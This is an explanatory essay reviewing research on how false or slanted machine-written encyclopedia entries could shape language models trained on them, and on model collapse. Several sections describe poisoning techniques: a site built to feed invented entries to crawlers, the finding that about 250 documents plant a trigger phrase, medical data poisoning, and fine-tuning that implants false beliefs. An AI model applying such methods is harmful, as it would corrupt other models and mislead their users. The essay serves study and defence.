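Halupedia, which Bartłomiej Strama and Tomasz Mamala launched in 2026, began as a way to pollute AI training data. It is an encyclopedia of invented subjects, with false histories, scholars and citations. Users supply the titles, and a language model writes an entry when somebody first follows a link to it. Each entry links to more entries that don't exist yet, so a crawler that followed those links could make the site produce new pages for as long as it kept crawling.

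Halupedia's entries have the same advantages as Grokipedia's. They are fluent and structured like an encyclopedia, so they should pass rule-based filters more often than random gibberish would. Their subjects are invented, so a duplicate check has no genuine article to match them against. The simplest defence is to block the whole site, which is easy because Halupedia is open about what it does. Copies on other websites, or an imitator that hid its purpose, would be harder to catch. There is no public evidence that Halupedia has reached any model's training set.

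## What a model learns from a false or slanted entry

An entry's effect on a model trained on it depends largely on how much other training text covers the same point. Nobody appears to have compared otherwise identical models trained with and without Grokipedia, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on invented or altered text and tested what they learned.

### How a fact enters the weights

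Each time a model trains on a passage that states a fact, it assigns that fact a slightly higher probability, but training on other text then undoes part of the gain. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that this forgetting follows a power law, fast at first and then slower. A model can state a fact at the end of training only if the fact appears often enough in the training data for the gains to build up, which would explain why models are bad at recalling obscure facts.

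Repeating the same words is an inefficient way to teach a model a fact. In the same experiments, models trained on duplicated text forgot faster. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained models on invented biographies and found that they answered questions about the people much better when training included several differently worded versions of each biography.

Citation laundering produces different wordings of the same claim. A duplicate filter can remove word-for-word copies, but it will miss a newspaper article, a blog post and a chatbot answer that each phrase the claim differently. The model then trains on all three versions and probably learns the claim better than it would from three identical copies.

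### One false version among many true ones

Suppose many pages say when a school opened, and a fraction f of them give the wrong year. If the model gives probability q to the wrong year and 1 − q to the right one, its average loss on these pages is:

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = f. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating each version as often as it appears. If one page in 200 is wrong, the wrong year gets a probability of 0.5 per cent, and if half the pages are wrong, it gets 50 per cent. If the program that runs the model always picks the most probable answer, it always outputs the majority version, even if only 51 per cent of the pages contain it. This protects readers from an isolated error but hides the true version once most pages contain the error.

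Real training could do better than this if something favoured true statements over false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the incorrect solutions contained random slips. In another, they all followed a single false rule. Krestnikov then measured:

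share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(false))

The sum includes every wrong answer the error-generating program could have produced for that problem. A model that merely copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

| Wrong answers in training | Share for the correct answer, 86 million weights | Same, 418 million to 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
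| One false rule throughout | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| Errors that follow a learnable pattern | Not tested | 43.1–44.7% |

The models modestly favored the truth over scattered errors, but usually not over consistent ones. They did show some preference for the truth over one false rule of a different design, though Krestnikov could not establish why. The low scores in the last row may also reflect models that were less sure of the correct answer but still preferred it to the wrong answer used in training.

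The frequency of the false rule had a strong effect. When it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72 per cent of cases, and when it supplied 80 per cent, the figure rose to 90 per cent. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent false substitutions, so that France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs did no better than chance at preferring the true ones.

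These models are tiny by current standards, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones. But the results suggest that the errors in a million entries from one system could do more damage than the same number of errors by unconnected people. People who independently get a date wrong will often give different wrong dates, so the correct date can still be the most common. If one program makes the same kind of mistake throughout an encyclopedia, or other sites copy its mistake, the errors reinforce each other.

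### Why rare subjects are most exposed

The relevant fraction is the false version's share of the text about one subject, which can differ greatly from its share of the whole training set. For a subject like the village councillor, a single Grokipedia entry might supply most of what a model could learn.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers replaced part of The Pile, a public training set, with false medical information on selected topics and trained models on the result. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre behind the study, replacing as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The corrupted models matched the uncorrupted ones on common medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

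Grokipedia could contain a similar amount of false text. One pass over its launch version would make up about 0.08 per cent of Olmo 3's training mix. If 1.8 per cent of that text were false, the rate Saeed and Razniewski measured in February 2026, false statements would make up about 0.0014 per cent of the mix. But the medical researchers concentrated their false statements on a few subjects, while Grokipedia's would be spread over hundreds of thousands and so have much less effect on any one of them.

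The medical topics also differed in how much other text covered them. In The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common medical terms, and the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. A false statement about a little-used drug would have fewer accurate statements to offset it.

### Whether the number or the share of documents matters

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the idea that the effect of altered text depends on its share of the training data. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. At every size tested, 250 altered documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made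 up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.

The two results are compatible. The phrase had no other meaning in the training data, so adding billions of tokens about other things did not weaken the new association. A false date of birth is different, because adding clean text usually adds pages with the right date. On this reading, the number of documents making a claim matters when nothing in the data competes with it, and their share matters when something does. The study did not test factual claims, and Anthropic, which took part in it, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

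GPT-3 picked up the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", a real example of a claim that went largely uncontradicted because few authors had any reason to write that no such technique existed.

Forgetting reduces the danger from false entries on rare subjects. If a claim appears only once in trillions of tokens, the model may retain almost no trace of it by the end of training, whether it was true or false. Its answer would then be a guess. The worst case is probably a subject that few sources cover but that appears several times in training, because a filter gave a long entry extra weight or other websites reworded the entry.

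### How firmly a false claim can hold

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed tests of what happens after a model learns a false claim. They further trained Meta's finished model Llama 3.3 70B on documents that supported one false claim at a time, 24 claims in all. The documents imitated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other kinds of writing. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

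Slocum and colleagues count a model as believing a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged and represents it internally in the same way as true statements. The model trained on the cake claim used the higher temperature even in tasks that did not mention it, such as estimating how much a bakery would spend on equipment maintenance.

Most of the claims were also hard to dislodge. When the researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles, agreement with the false claims fell only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model had little effect on most claims. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, a model built for extended reasoning, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

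Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The higher the probability a model assigned to a claim before this training, the more reliably the training instilled it.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true from false statements. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. Stricter probes, trained on other implanted claims, classified most of them as false. They failed on the most plausible claims, which were invented events from just before or after the end of the model's original training data. Errors in encyclopedias are often this plausible. For example, a wrong award or an extra job in a journalist's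 biography doesn't contradict any physics in the model's training data.

The same study supports the distinction between training and retrieval. When the researchers put a false claim in the model's instructions instead of its training data, the model applied it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. A model may abandon an error from a retrieved page just as easily, but the study's instructions were written to be as persuasive as possible, and a web page might have a different effect.

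The models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is far more text than would repeat an ordinary encyclopedia error. The average Grokipedia entry is about 5,000 tokens long, so 200 of them would have to discuss nothing but the same claim to reach 1 million. Making the documents more varied, without adding more of them, barely changed the answers to direct questions but made the models much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

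This was fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already finished pretraining. The false documents came last and made up half of the text, so the model had little opportunity to forget them. In pretraining, a few false pages would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The study therefore shows how persistent a false claim can be once a model has learned it, but provides little evidence of how often a model would learn one from an encyclopedia.

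### Whether looking like an encyclopedia helps

A model could in principle learn to trust text that looks like a reliable source, since such text usually agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained models on statements that each carried one of two markers, the first for accurate statements and the second for inaccurate ones. In later training, the models relied more on new statements with the first marker, even though nothing else showed which were accurate.

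Natural writing styles can act as such markers. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the model LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, each written in a different style. The model preferred details from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, and over those from social-media-style text in 60.7 per cent. It also preferred correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5 per cent of comparisons. In another set of models, the larger ones preferred newspaper style more strongly.

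Li and colleagues suspected that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with other text. They tested this by adding biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper-style or the novel-style details. The preference for newspaper style disappeared when the neutral biographies supported both sets of details equally, and reversed when nine out of ten supported the novel-style details. So agreement with other text can override style, at least in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not test whether pretraining creates these preferences in the same way.

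Slocum and colleagues found that signs of credibility had much less effect. Whether their false documents attributed a claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or nobody made no difference to how well models learned it. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened some of the results, but it also made the documents more generic. Their documents about a claim all agreed with one another, while Li and colleagues set two styles directly against each other. Signs of credibility may matter mainly when a model has to choose between conflicting texts.

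If so, a machine-written encyclopedia would benefit from Wikipedia's record of accuracy even if it were less accurate itself. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial style because they normally train on text alone. Grokipedia's entries have headings, dates and a neutral-sounding tone, and many contain accurate paragraphs from Wikipedia, so a false sentence among them looks like the true ones around it.

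More pretraining does not necessarily solve this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models a series of obviously true or false statements, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models' ability to distinguish what was true from what merely sounded true rose and fell during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

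A model could tell two encyclopedias apart more easily if its training data included their web addresses. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li found that adding each document's domain name helped models learn from sites rich in facts when the rest of the data was junk, even though no one had labelled the good sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested full addresses with models of up to 8 billion parameters and found consistent gains in general performance. Scrambled addresses helped too, which suggests the main benefit came from grouping pages by source.

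Later work is less encouraging. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that URLs improved performance, but could not explain why. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that adding source information could make a model worse at tasks with short prompts, because the model had become less able to infer the context. These papers did not set out to test whether a model gives less weight to an encyclopedia that is often wrong. Much of the newer research on source trust, including the work that *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reviews, names the source in the prompt, so it is more relevant to retrieval than to training.

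### What state media show about slant

The best evidence that slanted text in training data changes a model's answers comes from government-controlled news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set built from web crawls, for text that closely matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found over 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number from the Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent.

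Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the web, where readers and filters are less likely to recognise its origin.

Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2 13B, an older model that had seen little Chinese text, further training. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar events had a smaller effect, as did a random sample of Chinese web pages. The original model and the version trained on the random sample both answered that China was an autocracy, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it.

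Commercial models showed a related pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and English. They read the answers unlabelled and translated into one language. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. Across 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their language, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free.

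The cross-country result is only a correlation, and the training experiment used concentrated text late in training. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. Each result could have another explanation, but state influence on the training data fits all of them well. Waight and colleagues also repeated their tests of commercial models on newer models and found similar results.

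Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur. Grokipedia is large, and its political entries differ from Wikipedia's in a fairly consistent direction. But there is an enormous amount of other text in English, so any effect on a model's answers about politics in general is likely to be much weaker than in the Chinese experiments. Grokipedia's entries on minor politicians could have more influence, because there is less other text about them.

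A slant can also spread beyond the subjects in the training text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect faded as questions moved further from the original topics, but it still changed results on a test of gender bias. The same amount of slanted text would probably have less effect in pretraining, where it would carry much less weight than in fine-tuning.

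In the Ghent audit of politicians' biographies, even Grok 4 rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. A model can evidently apply a standard of neutrality that its own company's encyclopedia doesn't meet. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, three months before Grokipedia opened, so its rating isn't evidence of what a model learns from training on the entries. A better test would be to have a later Grok rate the same articles, if xAI disclosed that it had trained that version on Grokipedia.

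## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on model output

A model that trains on another model's text learns some of its errors and adds new ones when it writes. A third model may then train on the result. Researchers have variously reported that the errors pile up, cancel out or level off over many rounds, depending on what they assumed about the training data. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from statistical problems simple enough to solve exactly.

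### The experiment that gave collapse its name

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tail of the original data. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. An earlier version of the paper introduced the term in 2023.

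The researchers trace collapse to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical error, which arises because a model can write only a finite amount of text, so some rare things will be missing from it by chance. Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data however much it sees, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

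To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured its predictions by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning cut the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34.

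They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection the same size as the original, and they trained the next generation on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the whole experiment five times.

When none of the original text was kept, the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10 per cent of the original data was mixed in at every generation, the models became only slightly worse. The second setting also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain all of the difference.

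Given a passage about medieval church builders, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But even the first model, trained on real articles, had described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century, so its output was poor to begin with. The researchers also used the first model to measure how predictable the later generations' text was. The later models were losing variety, as more and more of their text was highly predictable, but they were also making new kinds of error, with a growing amount of text that the first model would almost never have produced.

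The method of generating text probably exaggerated the loss of variety. The researchers used beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, so it avoids rare wordings even when the model has learned them. They suspected that repetitive output might be to blame and penalised it, but this made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

### Two cases to work out by hand

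The statistical error is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose some measurements follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model is just a mean and a variance estimated from n samples. The next generation is fitted only to n new samples from that model's curve.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit such a model, chooses the numbers that make the samples most probable. For a bell curve, the estimated mean is the sample average m, and the estimated variance is the average squared distance from m. For any set of samples x_1, …, x_n:

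Σ(x_j − m)² = Σ(x_j − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first sum on the right has an expected value of nσ². The average of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the last term has an expected value of σ². That leaves (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of (1 − 1/n)σ². The loss happens because the sample average always lies in the middle of its own samples, which makes them look less spread out than they are. Each generation repeats it, so after t generations:

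expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples and 100 generations, this is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent of the original variance.

Most runs do worse than that, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. The median run keeps about 13 per cent of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of it, and such losses add up.

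Averages can hide what usually happens, so the master's thesis *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proved results that hold in almost every run. Ott found that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or older data stay in use.

An encyclopedia is more like a list of separate facts than a bell curve. Suppose a fact makes up a fraction p of the statements in a body of text, and a model writes n new statements with exactly the frequencies it saw. Each statement misses the fact with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

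(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a fact has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 statements, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes the fact. If the fact is missing and the next model is trained only on those statements, it gives the fact a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

A fact's chance of disappearing depends on np, its expected number of mentions. A fact with one expected mention has the same 37 per cent chance of disappearing whether the model writes a thousand statements or a trillion. With three expected mentions the chance falls to 5 per cent, and with ten to about 1 in 22,000. A fact that survives one generation can still become rarer by chance and disappear in a later one. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that the time taken to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the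 original text. For bell curves, the spread falls to nearly zero after about n generations.

Unlike frequency tables, real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, and they can sometimes work out a missing fact from related ones, so "never" is too strong outside this example.

If the process continues long enough, the data ends up as a single statement repeated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Position* that the number of generations this takes is proportional to the amount of data times its entropy, a measure of variety. The entropy factor seems to be wrong for very varied data, since a standard result from population genetics puts the average number of generations at no more than about twice the number of data items, however varied they are. But their conclusion holds either way. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could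 train trillions of models before total collapse. Rare facts, however, can disappear in the first generation.

### Keeping the old data

In both examples, the data are replaced each generation, so each model trains only on the output of the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that data on the web accumulate instead. It compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data and the output of every earlier model.

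They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The table gives the loss on the original kind of story (lower is better).

| Model and training | First generation | Fourth, accumulating | Fourth, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
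| Same, choosing likelier words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Same, one-fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 |
| Same, one-fifth of the stories, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 |
| Llama 2, about 125 million weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Every model got worse with replacement, but none did with accumulation. In the second row, the program picked high-probability words more often when writing the synthetic stories, and replacement did much more damage. That supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the collapse in the *Nature* experiment.

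The improvement under accumulation may be mostly due to extra training, since by the fourth generation the models were training on four times as much text. With one-fifth of the stories, four generations of accumulation cut the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but three passes over the original stories cut it to 1.99. The synthetic stories did no visible harm, but they helped much less than more training on the originals. But the amount of text doesn't explain the gap between the two regimes, because when Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the smallest model an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, its loss still rose to 2.18.

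They explained the gap using linear regression, which estimates the coefficients that connect some inputs to an output. The first generation has T noisy examples. Each later generation gets a new batch, made by applying the previous generation's coefficients to the same inputs and adding fresh noise. Let w_i be the estimate in generation i, and let e_i be the error that the noise in batch i would cause on its own. These errors are independent, and each has the same expected squared size, E.

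Under replacement, generation i learns the previous estimate plus a new error:

w_i = w_{i−1} + e_i

After n generations, the estimate contains n independent errors. Their expected squares add up to nE, so the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations.

Under accumulation, generation i has i batches of equal size. Because the inputs are the same in each, its estimate is the average of the estimates that the batches would give separately. The earlier batches average to w_{i−1}, and the new one gives w_{i−1} + e_i. The result is:

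w_i = [(i − 1)w_{i−1} + w_{i−1} + e_i] / i = w_{i−1} + e_i / i

The new batch makes up 1/i of the data, so it moves the estimate by only 1/i of its error. Squaring turns 1/i into 1/i², and the total after n generations is:

E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

However many terms it has, the sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Training data in generation n | Error compared with the first generation | After 100 generations |
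|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, T examples | n | 100 |
| Latest output only, nT examples | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| Original data and all output so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.63 |

By the hundredth generation, 1 per cent of the accumulated data are original, but the error is only 63 per cent higher than at the start. The error never falls below its starting level, because no new information about the world is added. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) proposes giving real and synthetic data different weights, and notes that accumulation still leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

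Accumulation also protects average performance better than detail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained an image model on photographs of celebrities' faces. Replacement eventually reduced its output to a single face. With accumulation, the error rose slowly and the generated faces still varied in major ways, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them.

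### Whether 1 per cent is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They found that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can lead to collapse, by which they mean that adding more data stops improving the model. They studied a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. When there are many more examples than coefficients, the test error is approximately:

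error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of coefficients, σ² the noise, p the synthetic share, and c² the mismatch between the synthetic and the real data. A larger training set reduces the first term but doesn't change the second, so if the synthetic share and the mismatch stay fixed, the error can't fall below p²c².

With 1 per cent synthetic data, that floor is only one ten-thousandth of c². If the noise and the mismatch are of equal size, the floor starts to dominate only when there are more than 10,000 examples for each coefficient. With 50 per cent synthetic data, the floor is a quarter of c² and would matter with far fewer examples.

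The two results differ because Dohmatob and colleagues hold the mismatch fixed. In the accumulation example, the synthetic data come from a model fitted to real data, and the mismatch shrinks because the model's error shrinks as T grows. Which result applies better to model-written text depends on whether more data would fix the errors in that text. A tendency built into a model or its instructions would be closer to a fixed mismatch.

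Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on a mixture of children's stories from an existing collection and stories generated by a small model trained on that collection. Even moderate amounts of generated stories slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to eventually plateau, or at least become much slower. They also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones, though in their theory this tendency can reverse.

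*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, states almost the opposite rule, that keeping even 1 per cent of real data makes a large difference. Both can be right because they make different comparisons. The thesis compares a little real data with training on no real data, where the error can grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues compare a little synthetic data with training on no synthetic data, where the error can fall towards zero.

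### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers in this field often argue about model collapse while using different definitions of it. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on the average error on real data, and count any increase, only a catastrophic increase, or only an increase that never stops. Four describe changes in the distribution of a model's outputs: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of cases disappear or blur together, rare cases disappear, or things appear that the real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how quickly extra data improve a model.

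Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In a 2023 study, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face-image generator over successive generations, adding each generation's output to the training data. Its image-quality score became twice as bad by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse because the images had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same result showed that accumulation avoids collapse, because the decline had stopped.

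Whether the *Nature* experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from the 2023 version, noted that perplexity rose, fell again and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. The experiment shows collapse if the term covers the appearance of text that the original model would never have written, but not if it means an error that grows for ever.

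Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance between the fitted bell curve and the true one grows without limit. It grows because the estimated mean drifts, not because the tails vanish. If the variance estimate divides by n − 1, the expected squared drift after t generations is tσ²/n, which has no upper limit. If it divides by n, as maximum likelihood does, the expected squared drift is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)^t], which never exceeds σ². Whether this model collapses, in the sense of unlimited error, therefore depends on a choice of divisor that hardly matters in a single large sample.

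Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error in future models won't rise catastrophically or without limit, because developers keep old data and improve their filters. They expect some loss of rare data but could not say how much or how fast. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise lists worse performance on rare entities as an early sign of collapse. For a reference work with millions of entries on minor subjects, the loss of rare data is the definition of collapse that matters most, and average error measures it poorly.

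### When keeping the old data is not enough

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied maximum likelihood estimation in general to see how far the favorable results on accumulation extend beyond linear regression. In their setup, each generation adds n samples from the latest model to the pool and refits the model to everything in it.

They proved that the error stays at roughly the level of the first fit, even as the share of real data approaches zero, if the models meet three conditions. A small change in a model's parameters must change the probabilities only slightly and smoothly, every parameter must leave a detectable trace in the data, and all the models under consideration must allow the same outcomes. The number of samples per generation must also grow with the number of generations, but only very slowly.

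Without such conditions, accumulation can fail almost at once. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the real data lie evenly between 0 and 1, but the model can also place probability between 2 and 3. The first fit is excellent because it places only about 1/(4n) of its probability there, where n is the number of samples the model then generates. Even so, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of those samples lands between 2 and 3. They designed the model so that one such point makes the next fit put a tall, narrow spike of probability on it. The second model is then badly wrong, although all the real data are still in the pool.

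They call their examples artificial and doubt that a model could fail this way unless tiny changes in its parameters had huge effects. They also think that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. That seems reasonable for the smoothness condition but is less clear for the one about detectable traces, because large networks have many redundant weights, and changing some of them together can leave the output almost the same. The theorem is reassuring about models that meet its conditions, but it isn't guaranteed to apply to a commercial language model.

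### How much new human text is enough

The accumulation results above assume that no new real data arrive after the first generation, which is too pessimistic because people are still writing. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) adds new real data to the bell-curve problem. In each round, a share α of the new batch comes from the latest model and the rest from the real distribution. The fitting procedure pools all the samples, which aren't labeled as real or model-generated.

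They proved that the estimates converge to the truth if, and only if, this sum over all rounds t is infinite:

Σ (1 − α_t) · b_t / N_{t+1}

Here b_t is the size of the new batch and N_{t+1} is the size of the pool after the batch is added, so each term is the new real data as a share of the pool. With batches of equal size, b_t / N_{t+1} shrinks like 1/t because the pool keeps growing. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, is enough.

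The error can still fall to zero if the share of real data shrinks towards zero slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t in round t is enough because the sum of 1/(t ln t) is infinite, but 1/√t is too small because the sum of 1/(t√t) is finite. After 1,000 rounds, these shares are about 14 per cent and 3 per cent. If the share shrinks too fast, the error stops falling at some level above zero. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value.

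Convergence may still be far too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above one half it slows down sharply:

| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 95% | About 1,000 times |
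| 99% | About 10^15 times |

At 99 per cent, a model that is certain to reach the truth eventually would make almost no progress in practice.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. When every round included some new real images, the generator always scored better than it had at the start, though it stopped improving early if the share of synthetic images was high. Without new real images, it never improved, but its decline was limited. These results match the theory fairly well, but the proofs cover only bell curves, which have no separate rare facts to lose.

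*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), published the same month, uses measurements from one generation to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a set level within a fixed number of generations. Each model in the study trains on a fixed amount of new real data and a fixed amount of its predecessor's output. A developer who plans to train only a few more generations would find such a forecast more useful than a theorem about infinitely many generations.

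### Which assumptions fit the web

Pure replacement describes the web poorly because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Developers keep old crawls, and Olmo 3's developers also kept an old copy of Wikipedia.

Machine text can still replace human text on a small scale, for example if a duplicate filter like Olmo 3's keeps a newer machine copy and drops the human original. Musk's plan to retrain Grok on its own rewrite of human knowledge would deliberately replace human text.

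Developers train on only part of what they collect, so plain accumulation doesn't quite describe their practice either. Olmo 3's final mix contains about one in 80 pages from the raw crawl. In experiments where models train on a sample of an accumulating pool, the error appears to level off, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

People also keep adding new text to the web, which makes it more like the setting that Turgeman and Tirer studied. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of crawled pages already contain text that a model wrote or edited. Since that share is rising, it is probably higher among newly added pages, and could be close to the 50 per cent at which convergence slows. But a page that a person wrote and a model edited still contains new human information, so counting it as fully synthetic would be too pessimistic.

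Most of these studies follow a single model and its descendants, but many models contribute text to the web. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each source of text to each model that trains on it. They say a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

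Whether models collapse depends on which models train on which others' output. A model can train entirely on other models' output without collapsing, provided that each of those models traces back to a stable source such as natural data. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from it, even though the second also has a stable source. In practice, almost every large model has trained on plenty of human text, so a model completely cut off from such text is unlikely. However, Wu and colleagues assume that all the models are being trained to learn the same thing, which isn't true if a company sets out to make its encyclopedia differ from the others.

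A shared bias is more dangerous than random error. The bound of π²/6 depends on the errors being independent, so that they partly cancel. Suppose instead that every generation's output also leans in the same direction by an amount b, compared with the model that wrote it. The accumulation formula becomes:

w_i = w_{i−1} + (b + e_i) / i

The random part still levels off. The shared part adds up to b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but without limit. It reaches about 4b after 100 generations and 6.5b after 1,000.

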